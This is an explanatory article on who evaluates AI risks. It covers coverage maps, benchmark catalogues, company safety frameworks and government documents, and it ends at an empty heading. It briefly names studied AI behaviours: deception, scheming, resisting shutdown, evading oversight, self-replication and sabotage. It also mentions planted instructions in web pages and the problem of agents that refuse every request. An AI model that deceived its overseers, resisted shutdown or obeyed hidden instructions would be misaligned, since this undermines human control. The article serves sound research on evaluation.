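# Who tests which AI risks: what maps of AI evaluation show about repeated work and gaps

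## How a map of AI testing is built and read

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what effects it has when people use it. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a company's network, deceive the person supervising it, or repeat private details from its training data. Each of these belongs to a different risk domain, or class of possible harm. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. Others use red-teaming, in which people attack a model and record any harmful behaviour they provoke.

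Companies, government bodies, non-profits and academics all run such tests, often on the same few models, and no public register lists everything they have done. Several research groups have tried to compile parts of such a register as coverage maps, which are tables showing which organizations test which risk domains on which models. Funders can use these maps to look for dangers that nobody is studying, and developers can use them to find out whether an outside group has already run a test they are about to pay for.

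Legislators have their own reason to use maps of AI testing, because they have begun to write outside testing into law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and to Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Such rules depend on there being enough testers who, between them, look at the right things.

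### Who tests, and where they report

Developers test their own models, before release and after it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes these first-party tests from second-party tests by contractors and third-party tests by outsiders. It argues for using outsiders because thousands of them are willing to take part, they are varied, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, adds that outsiders can choose independently which risks to test. This matters for a map of testing because a developer that chooses its own tests also decides which risks to leave untested. A simpler division has only two groups, first-party evaluations, which the developer runs or reports, and third-party evaluations, which anyone else runs, including governments.

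*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialized outside testers are a handful of non-profits and government institutes, with perhaps a few hundred people working full-time on the most advanced models. It puts METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, at roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception, at 15 to 20. SecureBio concentrates on biological risk. AISI is larger, with over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Academics also run many tests on publicly available models, usually with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

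These organizations publish their records in different places. Developers often release a new model with a system card (also called a model card) that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Outside testers write their own reports, academics publish papers, and public leaderboards rank models by score.

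These documents follow no common template. Brundage and colleagues found that some developers mention outside evaluators in a system card without naming them. They wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without identifying the assessors. Government bodies have noticed the problem. For example, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out disclosure principles meant to make evaluations comparable and help evaluators coordinate.

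### The 2023 consortium proposal

People complained about how testers spread their effort before most of the maps were made. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body in which AI developers and third-party evaluators would divide the testing between them. The paper uses "societal-scale risks" to mean harms to whole nations or to large systems such as finance and supply chains.

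Their paper contains an early coverage map, a list of the third-party evaluators publicly known in September 2023. They called it non-exhaustive, and it has six entries:

- the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested for self-proliferation (a model copying itself and acquiring resources) and deception;
- Apollo Research tested for deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals;
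- Palisade Research tested for cyber-offence and self-proliferation;
- the RAND Corporation tested for biological and cyber risks;
- ScaleAI, a private firm, tested for factuality, reasoning and responsibility;
- the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tested for deception and for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues objected first to the lack of variety among these testers. In their view, only RAND had a strong record of objective research. The others had close ties to the companies whose models they tested, which might lead them to neglect risks awkward for those companies, such as the concentration of economic and political power. Limited access made this worse by giving an advantage to evaluators with friends inside a company. OpenAI ran a researcher access programme with an opaque admission process, and Anthropic and Google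 DeepMind had no such programme.

They also thought that testers would allocate their effort badly. As the number of evaluators grew, uncoordinated groups might duplicate each other's work while scarce experts were needed elsewhere. Evaluators might concentrate on tractable risks, where progress and rewards come faster, and neglect speculative ones. Evaluators had no public forum, so they had to learn what others had found through personal contacts, academic publications or haphazard searches of preprints.

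To illustrate bad allocation, the authors imagined a world in which half of all evaluators worked on deception and none on concentration of power or long-horizon planning. Their own list of six organizations comes close to this hypothetical. Three tested for some form of deception, and none named either of the other two risks. But six organizations are too few to prove much, and two of the entries end in an unspecified "other", which could include those risks. The authors also warned that tests might be duplicated in the future, but they did not count any duplicates.

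They proposed a consortium that would assign tests according to each evaluator's strengths and accredit evaluators by type of risk. It could also set the prices of evaluations so that every risk attracted an evaluator. They wanted to keep some overlap because the science was young, and they regarded diversity and redundancy as the two most powerful tools for making results trustworthy. They conceded that a new body might make coordination harder by adding a layer of communication, and concluded that coordination mattered more than the consortium itself.

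Part of this diagnosis is out of date. The two government institutes now test leading models before release, and in December 2025 eight organizations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the complaint about variety still partly holds.

### Four choices behind every map

Anyone who makes a coverage map has to decide who gets a row, which risks get a column, what evidence fills a cell, and what to count. Two careful people can make different choices and produce tables that seem to contradict each other.

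Some tests are hard to assign to a row. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, partly to demonstrate how leading developers can work together on safety, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Each company was an outsider to the model it tested, but also a commercial rival with an interest in how the industry looks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had twenty sources from developers who reported results for both their own and other companies' models. They labelled results for a developer's own models first-party and results for other companies' models third-party. A map-maker who cares about independence from the industry would want a stricter rule.

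Contractors raise a similar difficulty, since a test that a hired firm runs and the developer publishes fits both definitions given earlier. Authorship does too, because if a non-profit writes a test and a company runs it on its own model, the map-maker may credit either or both. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) noted in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred.

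The columns come from a risk taxonomy, which divides AI risks into domains and subdomains. No single taxonomy is generally accepted. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Brundage and colleagues use four broad categories: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Reuel and colleagues chose seven dimensions of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental harm and the working conditions of content moderators, and acknowledged that the concept of social impact is itself contested.

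They looked at reports from AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they covered topics such as biosecurity, which fell outside the seven dimensions. The exclusion was reasonable, but it means that three of the most active testers of severe risks are missing from that part of the dataset. Their absence has nothing to do with how much they test.

A harm can also fall outside every column. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that when developers fix a set of harms in advance, even thorough testers who work within that set will miss any harm left out of it. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts brought out harms in a current model that English benchmarks had missed. A map with a column for "hate speech" but none for language would show hate speech as tested even if the tests were only in English.

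The evidence for a cell in the map varies in strength. A company may promise in its safety framework to test for cyberattack capability, it may mention in a system card that an outside group did so, or someone may publish the method and scores. A map built from promises will usually look fuller than one built from published results. AISI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have each analysed what safety frameworks have in common, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These analyses record what companies intend to do, but they cannot show that anyone tested a given model.

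A published result may justify marking a risk as only partly covered. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of the reliability of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) as limited and lacking standardization. In a yes-or-no table, a single weak study would be enough to mark agent reliability as covered.

Finally, maps differ in the unit they count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed organizations. Reuel and colleagues scored reports and other sources, 186 from the time of a model's release and 248 from later. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts each evaluation that developers cite, 519 of them in 75 system cards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer-run project on how testers report their findings, takes the individual benchmark score as its unit. If one company's system card describes ten tests that yielded 40 scores, it can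 correctly add 1, 10 or 40 to the total, depending on the unit.

### Coverage and repetition

Two simple measures summarize a map. Coverage is the share of risk domains with at least one tester. The repetition rate is the share of tests beyond the first in each domain. If a map has *D* domains, of which *k* have at least one test, and *n* tests in all, then

coverage = *k* / *D*

repetition rate = (*n* − *k*) / *n*

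In this invented example, ten organizations each run one test on the same model, and each test belongs to exactly one of five domains.

| Risk domain | Tests | Tests beyond the first |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 3 |
| Cyber | 3 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 2 | 1 |
| Manipulation | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

Four of the five domains have a tester, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Six of the ten tests come after the first in their domain, so the repetition rate is 6/10, or 60%. A reader who sees only these two numbers might well conclude that the testers are wasting more than half their effort.

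Suppose a second map-maker divides cyber into three subdomains, such as finding software flaws, writing malicious code and moving through a network after a break-in, and each of the three cyber tests addresses a different one. The map now has seven domains, six of them tested. Although the tests are the same, coverage rises to 6/7, about 86%, and the repetition rate falls to 4/10.

Coarser columns move the figures the other way. *The AI risk repository* puts cyberattacks and weapons into one subdomain. Merging the two in the invented example leaves four domains, with seven tests in the largest, so coverage falls to 3/4 and repetition rises to 7/10. Finer columns improve the figures only where there are enough tests to spread across them. If the map-maker splits the untested privacy domain in the original example into three, coverage falls to 4/7 and repetition stays at 6/10.

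Some repetition is also unavoidable. Ten tests spread over five domains must include at least five repeats, even if every domain is tested. The invented map has six, one more than the minimum, because no test covers privacy. After cyber is split, the minimum is three and the actual number is four. In both cases, one test could move to privacy without leaving another domain untested. A repetition rate of 60% therefore means little without the number of tests and domains.

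The rate also depends on the unit counted. If the developer alone had run all four weapons tests in the example, counting organizations instead of tests would leave the weapons domain with one tester and no repetition, and the rate for the whole map would be 3/7, about 43%. Pooling models can also overstate repetition, because two groups that test cyber on different companies' models have not repeated each other's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that even a single model may yield different conclusions under different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks. Comparing percentages from two maps is safe only if both maps are based on the same four choices.

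### Useful repeats, wasted repeats and missing records

The repetition rate counts replication and duplication alike. In replication, a tester checks an earlier result by independent means. Duplication adds little or no information. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned against unnecessary duplication and, in the same paragraph, asked for coordinated independent verification.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) uses more practical terms. In replication testing, an outside assessor re-runs the developer's own evaluation, ideally with the same prompts and scoring. In a robustness assessment, the assessor examines the same safety claim with a different method. Both can count as replication in the broader sense used here. In supplementation, the assessor brings expertise or staff that the developer lacks and may design a new test, which need not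 repeat earlier work.

Re-running a test can expose mistakes in the original code, or show that a model's score varies widely with small changes in wording. It also takes time and computing power, and it may require a nearly identical version of the model along with full documentation, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is often hard to obtain. Assessors therefore tend to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

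The four weapons tests in the invented example could fit this pattern. The developer runs one test and finds the model just below its danger threshold. A government institute re-runs that test, and a team of biologists tries a different method. A fourth group then repeats the developer's test with the same questions and settings, unaware that the institute has already done so. Three of the four tests count as repetition, but only the last looks like waste. To tell useful repetition from waste, a map-maker needs to know the method, model version and date of each test, and a passing mention in a system card rarely includes all three.

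Blank cells need the same care. A gap is a domain or model that no organization in the map is recorded as testing, but the record may be incomplete. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. A map-maker working from public reports cannot place those tests in the right cells. Brundage and colleagues attribute much of the wider lack of public reporting to evaluators' private contracts, which often restrict what they may disclose. They accept that some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, but they do not think this explains most of what is missing.

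Unpublished tests can affect coverage and repetition differently, depending on which risk they test. If someone had tested the invented model for privacy without publishing the result, true coverage would be 5/5 and the repetition rate would fall to 6/11. If the unpublished test were instead a fifth one on weapons, coverage would stay at 4/5 and repetition would rise to 7/11. Estimating how many such tests exist requires data from outside the map, but a map-maker can at least mark "no published test found" differently from "the testers confirm that they ran none".

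## Catalogues of AI safety tests and benchmarks

Some research groups search the literature for benchmarks, datasets and other evaluation methods, and catalogue them by risk. Such a catalogue is easier to compile than a coverage map because it draws mostly on published papers. It can show that nobody has published a test for a particular risk, but it usually leaves out which organizations have run each test and on which models.

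### Three gaps in an early catalogue

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) catalogues more than 200 evaluations of systems that generate text, images, audio or video. The team, all from Google DeepMind, searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organizations, combining names of risks with names of leading models. They also read those models' system cards, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They included a test only if it was published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 with results from running it on a generative system. They searched only in English and did not check the quality of the tests.

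They defined evaluation broadly, to include datasets with a metric, red-teaming exercises and studies of people using a chatbot. They labelled each evaluation by method, risk area, modality (text, image, audio or video) and how much of the surrounding context it took into account. Capability tests examine only what the model produces, human-interaction tests study people using the system, and systemic-impact tests look for effects on society, such as changes in employment.

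The first gap was in modality. They found four evaluations of audio output and none of video. An earlier round of the same work, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), reported that 75% of evaluations targeted text.

The second gap was in the risks tested. Representation and toxicity, which covers stereotypes, skewed portrayals of social groups and abusive content, had 95 evaluations. Malicious use, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm had few. The 95 evaluations also overlapped, since 23% of them measured bias through the association between binary gender and occupation.

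The third gap was context. For the earlier round, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6% of evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. A capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods, for instance, but not whether anyone believes them.

The list of neglected risks is less stable than the other two findings. In 2023 it included information and safety harms, such as leaks of private data, but in 2024 malicious use replaced them. The later search ended only two months after the earlier paper appeared, so the change more likely came from extra searching or relabelling than from a shift in what people were testing.

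Rauh and colleagues also concluded from the empty combinations of risk and modality that practitioners had no off-the-shelf tools for them, so nobody could at the time evaluate those risks in every type of system. This conclusion is weaker for video, where the column is empty partly because of the entry rule. They acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had already published tests for harms in video, but these tests didn't qualify because nobody had applied them to a generative system.

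### Known hazards and unknown ones

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and asked how much the designers had to know about a risk before they could test for it. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They read and labelled benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared, which happened after about 160, and continued to 210 to confirm this. A second author checked each label, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

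They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management device that separates awareness of a risk from understanding of it.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks that testers already monitor | ToxiGen, which uses established prompts to measure toxic text | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Risks that testers expect but do not fully understand | Jade, which searches for new ways past a model's safeguards | 33 (16%) |
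| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | CARNOVEL, which treats failure on unfamiliar data as a safety problem | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | LLMArena, which revealed herding among interacting models | 2 (1%) |

Their case against this distribution comes from safety engineering, where analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of each failure. A benchmark with fixed prompts detects only the failures its designers thought of, and Yu and colleagues warn that a system optimized against expected risks often remains vulnerable to unexpected ones. A model could therefore pass every benchmark in the catalogue without its developer learning anything about how much risk remains.

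This is correct as a claim about coverage. An unlisted hazard is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the coverage fraction, so a map can reach 100% no matter how many hazards its maker didn't think of.

The available data offer little support for treating tests of known risks as indirect evidence about unknown ones, on the theory that a carefully trained model should do well on both. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on four benchmarks that together test three known risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails, and breaking rules to reach a goal. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but if a good score on one known risk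 predicts so little about another, it is weak evidence about a risk that nobody has described.

The argument is stronger than the 81% figure used to illustrate it. Yu and colleagues searched for the word "benchmark", and benchmarks have fixed tasks by definition. People looking for unexpected risks often use open-ended red-teaming, incident reports or user studies, and many would not call the results benchmarks. This search should therefore find a high share of predefined risks even if testers elsewhere were exploring widely.

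Their stopping rule causes a second problem. They read until nothing new appeared, which is a reasonable way to find the kinds of benchmark that exist but does not produce the representative sample needed to estimate percentages. They call their counts indicative. Still, the imbalance is so large that a modest bias in the sample would not reverse it.

A risk's category can also change over time. Yu and colleagues place a study by Perez and others among the unknown unknowns because it uncovered unanticipated behaviour such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have since built datasets to measure sycophancy, which makes it a known risk. Known risks are already the largest category, and newly discovered risks add to it, so some imbalance would remain even if researchers explored well. Yu and colleagues do not say what a healthy balance would be.

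Their remedies vary in strength. They found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, and asking the rest to do so would take little effort. They also suggest adding a safety margin, as engineers do, by treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on risk in real use. But their own calculations show that the failure rate on deliberately harmful prompts can far exceed the rate in ordinary use. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 4.9% of the hateful or toxic requests in one benchmark. Such requests make up about 0.14% of real conversations in the dataset they used, so the estimated frequency of these failures is about 7 in 100,000 queries. A safety margin also can't account for unknown hazards, because they have no estimate to enlarge.

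### Why the two reviews cannot show a trend

The two catalogues are nearly the same size, but their methods are not comparable enough for this to show how much the field grew between 2023 and 2026.

| | Rauh and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any evaluation method, including studies of people | Benchmarks only |
| Systems | Generative AI, with results from at least one run | Any AI system |
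| Aim of the search | As many evaluations as possible up to December 2023 | Enough benchmarks to stop finding new patterns |
| Main labels | Harm area, modality, context | State of knowledge about the risk, scoring, validity |

Yu and colleagues stopped at 210 benchmarks because they judged that they had reviewed enough, so that number does not measure how many exist. Their labels also differ from the earlier ones. Tests for gender bias in job descriptions and tests for racist insults would both count under "representation" in the 2024 paper and under "known knowns" in the 2026 paper. The two papers do not provide a way to calculate whether bias tests became a larger or smaller share of the total.

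The two catalogues have similar findings on context. In the DeepMind work, 85.6% of the tests were capability tests, and Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on a single exchange with an isolated model. But a test can involve a long conversation and still include no human user, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress.

Other catalogues give better evidence of change over time. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 17 were published in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Some of that growth reuses earlier material. Of the 2024 datasets, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier ones, compared with 10 of those from 2023. A catalogue that counts datasets can therefore count the same question several times.

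More safety benchmarks now also test AI agents. Li and colleagues found two such benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by March 2026, almost all of which came out too late to be included in the DeepMind review.

### What the newer catalogues add

Li and colleagues marked which of ten risks each of their 40 agent benchmarks covers, and whether each risk was a stated target or only came up in some test cases. Every risk had some coverage. They rated coverage high for privacy and tool misuse, low for effects on the wider environment, such as financial damage or tampered software, and very low for robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords its task.

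They warn that such counts overstate how deeply anyone has tested a risk. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 place the agent in a sandbox, an isolated setting with limited realism, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe. Only six test for dangers from the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most of the others confront the agent with a hostile user, a planted instruction or other agents.

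The first author assigned the coverage labels, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues say this probably overstates the labels' reliability because the models could see the existing labels.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) is a catalogue that also runs the tests it lists. It uses *The AI risk repository* to link 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and links those harms to the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, one of which is loss of control. Its software filters out near-duplicates and tests every model under the same conditions on the remaining 1,188 questions and tasks, an average of about 63 per benchmark. The dashboard shows how each model scored as well as which tests exist. The results cover only the benchmarks one team selected,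 and they don't show which tests developers or government institutes have run.

### Tests that exist and tests that someone runs

Unless its compilers run the tests themselves, a catalogue shows how many tests exist, not how often they are used. Suppose a catalogue lists twelve tests for privacy and one for self-replication. If nobody has run the privacy tests on a current model, but five developers have each run the self-replication test independently, the catalogue would wrongly suggest that privacy is the better-tested risk, and adding a thirteenth privacy test would make it more misleading.

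Röttger and colleagues compared their 144 datasets with the documents that accompany new language models and with popular benchmark collections, and found that both use only a small fraction of the available datasets. Some of the older datasets also suit current models poorly because researchers designed them for early systems that filled in a missing word or completed a sentence. Most newer datasets use questions and instructions instead.

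In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked at which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents. All five used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and four used HumanEval, a coding test. Two used BBQ, which measures social bias, and two used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With MMLU, all five companies measured the same thing, but mostly in different models, so their shared use of it does not count as repetition.

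Prandi and colleagues then used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's code. Five of the benchmarks came from the companies' documents. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own.

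*Bench-2-CoP* concludes that public benchmarks leave loss-of-control dangers untested, but its sample is too narrow to support that. It covered six general question sets, such as MMLU and BBQ, none of them designed to detect self-replication. The catalogue by Li and colleagues includes benchmarks for scheming and resisting shutdown, at least two of which date from 2026, after that paper appeared. The lack of coverage in *Bench-2-CoP*'s sample shows only that widely used benchmarks are a poor source of evidence about loss of control.

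When a test becomes popular, people may also use it for purposes far from its original one. Rauh and colleagues describe how researchers created Winogender and WinoBias to study how language models decide whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted these narrow measures of gender and occupation as general tests of social bias, and OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL-E 2 applied a similar idea to pictures. A catalogue that lists Winogender once doesn't show how heavily the field relies on it.

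An empty category in a catalogue may not mean that no tests exist. Röttger and colleagues included only datasets that anyone can download, but a group that writes questions about making a biological weapon has good reason to keep them private. Catalogues of open tests will therefore tend to undercount tests for the most dangerous knowledge. The tests they do list may also be inconclusive. Apollo Research (2024) described existing evaluations as mostly spot checks, which provide some evidence about a risk but do not cover it sufficiently.

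Anyone mapping which tests people have run has to start from results. *Evaluation Cards* starts from published benchmark scores, and Reuel and colleagues started from reports on social impact.

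## Risks named in company safety frameworks and government documents

Companies use their safety frameworks to name the risks they intend to address, and governments use laws, bills and agency guidance. Maps of these documents have an advantage over catalogues of benchmarks because each entry comes from a known company or public body, but the entries record only what those organisations intend to do.

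### Twelve company frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI written largely for policymakers, has a table of 12 such frameworks. The table lists the risks each covers and what the developer will do at each level of risk.

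The entries follow each company's own wording, so they need coding before anyone can count them. In the matrix below, "Yes" means the entry names the risk explicitly. "Partly" means the risk appears only as an example, the company has it "under assessment", or a broad phrase such as "advanced autonomy" could include it. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human oversight, and the column includes misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

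| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
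| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Naver | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – |
| **Yes / Partly** | 10 / 1 | 9 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| **Total** | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The first two columns hold 22 of the 39 filled cells, and their two blanks are doubtful. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a general entry for misuse that gives biochemical weapons as an example and might well include cyberattack. Cohere, a Canadian company, has an equally general entry for malicious use that gives malware and child sexual exploitation as examples.

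The coding rule matters most for loss of control, which would count as named in three frameworks on a strict reading and six on a generous one. The weapons column combines six frameworks that name the whole CBRN group (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) with five that name only biological or chemical weapons. A separate column for nuclear and radiological weapons would therefore total six.

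Both marks for discrimination come from NVIDIA and Cohere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these two companies emphasize risks specific to particular domains, while most other developers concentrate on catastrophes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their permission). Neither appears in any of the twelve entries. This is partly by design, since the Seoul commitments were about severe risks, and a company could reasonably deal with intimate imagery in its usage rules instead.

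The matrix has no rows for eight companies, so it doesn't show which risks they test for. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, as having signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

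### What the 2026 revisions change

At least two of the twelve rows are out of date. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and kept revising it, reaching version 3.4 in July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets out four capability thresholds. The first two cover helping people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers automating research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. The thresholds do not include radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyber operations, which version 2.2 had under assessment. Anthropic's row therefore gains a mark for loss of control and loses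 its partial mark for cyberattack.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table covers OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. If both documents count, OpenAI gains marks in the table for manipulation and loss of control.

| Risk domain | Frameworks in the original table | With the 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic documents |
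|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 11 |
| Cyberattack | 11 | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 8 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 4 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 |

The right-hand column updates only these two companies. Any revisions by the other ten would alter the totals again.

Whether OpenAI's new document belongs in the matrix is debatable. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and its four risks are the four specified in the EU's code of practice. The extra marks may therefore reflect the code's wording as much as any new testing. Anthropic leaves legal requirements that go beyond its policy to separate documents. A map that counts both of OpenAI's documents but only Anthropic's main policy will make OpenAI's coverage look broader, even if the two companies have promised regulators the same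 things.

### The CSET and MIT map of government documents

Government documents name a much wider range of risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. CSET researchers and the MIT AI Risk Initiative are using it to map which risks these documents address. CSET describes a pilot with more than 950 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covered more than 1,000 by March 2026.

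A language model does the coding. The researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole archive. It gives each document a score from 1 to 3 for each of the 24 subdomains in *The AI risk repository*:

- 1 means that the document does not mention the risk;
- 2 means a brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures;
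- 3, or "good coverage", means explicit measures with clear procedures, typically taking up at least a paragraph.

The document has to address the risk itself. A bill that creates an AI oversight committee, for example, does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these scores to study 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They calculated two figures for each risk:

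breadth = documents that mention the risk / 684

depth = documents with good coverage / documents that mention the risk

The table gives a selection of their results, from the most mentioned subdomain to the least.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 40.1% |
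| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0% |
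| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | – |

The last three were also the least covered subdomains in the larger pilot. Devaluation of human effort happens when AI-generated art, writing or inventions undermine the industries and skills that depend on people. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or setting off a chain of failures. AI welfare concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. Hung and colleagues suggest that economic harms receive little attention because they involve contested values and affect many groups, and that multi-agent risks are so new and technical that legislators have not settled who is accountable.

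The percentages are not comparable with those in the company matrix, because a company framework is supposed to list all the severe risks the company is managing, while a bill may deal with only one. The order of the risks is more informative. Company frameworks mention weapons and cyberattack far more often than discrimination, but in the federal documents the gap is small, at 112 mentions to 87. None of the twelve company entries includes privacy, which 184 federal documents mention.

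*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores company frameworks and government documents on one scale, where 3 means a provision with enforcement. Anthropic's policy gets 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act, but only 0.3 for economic and systemic risks. These scores are one person's judgements, though they fit the pattern in the matrix. Only 2% of the cells scored 3, nearly all of them for EU law.

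### How reliable the coding is

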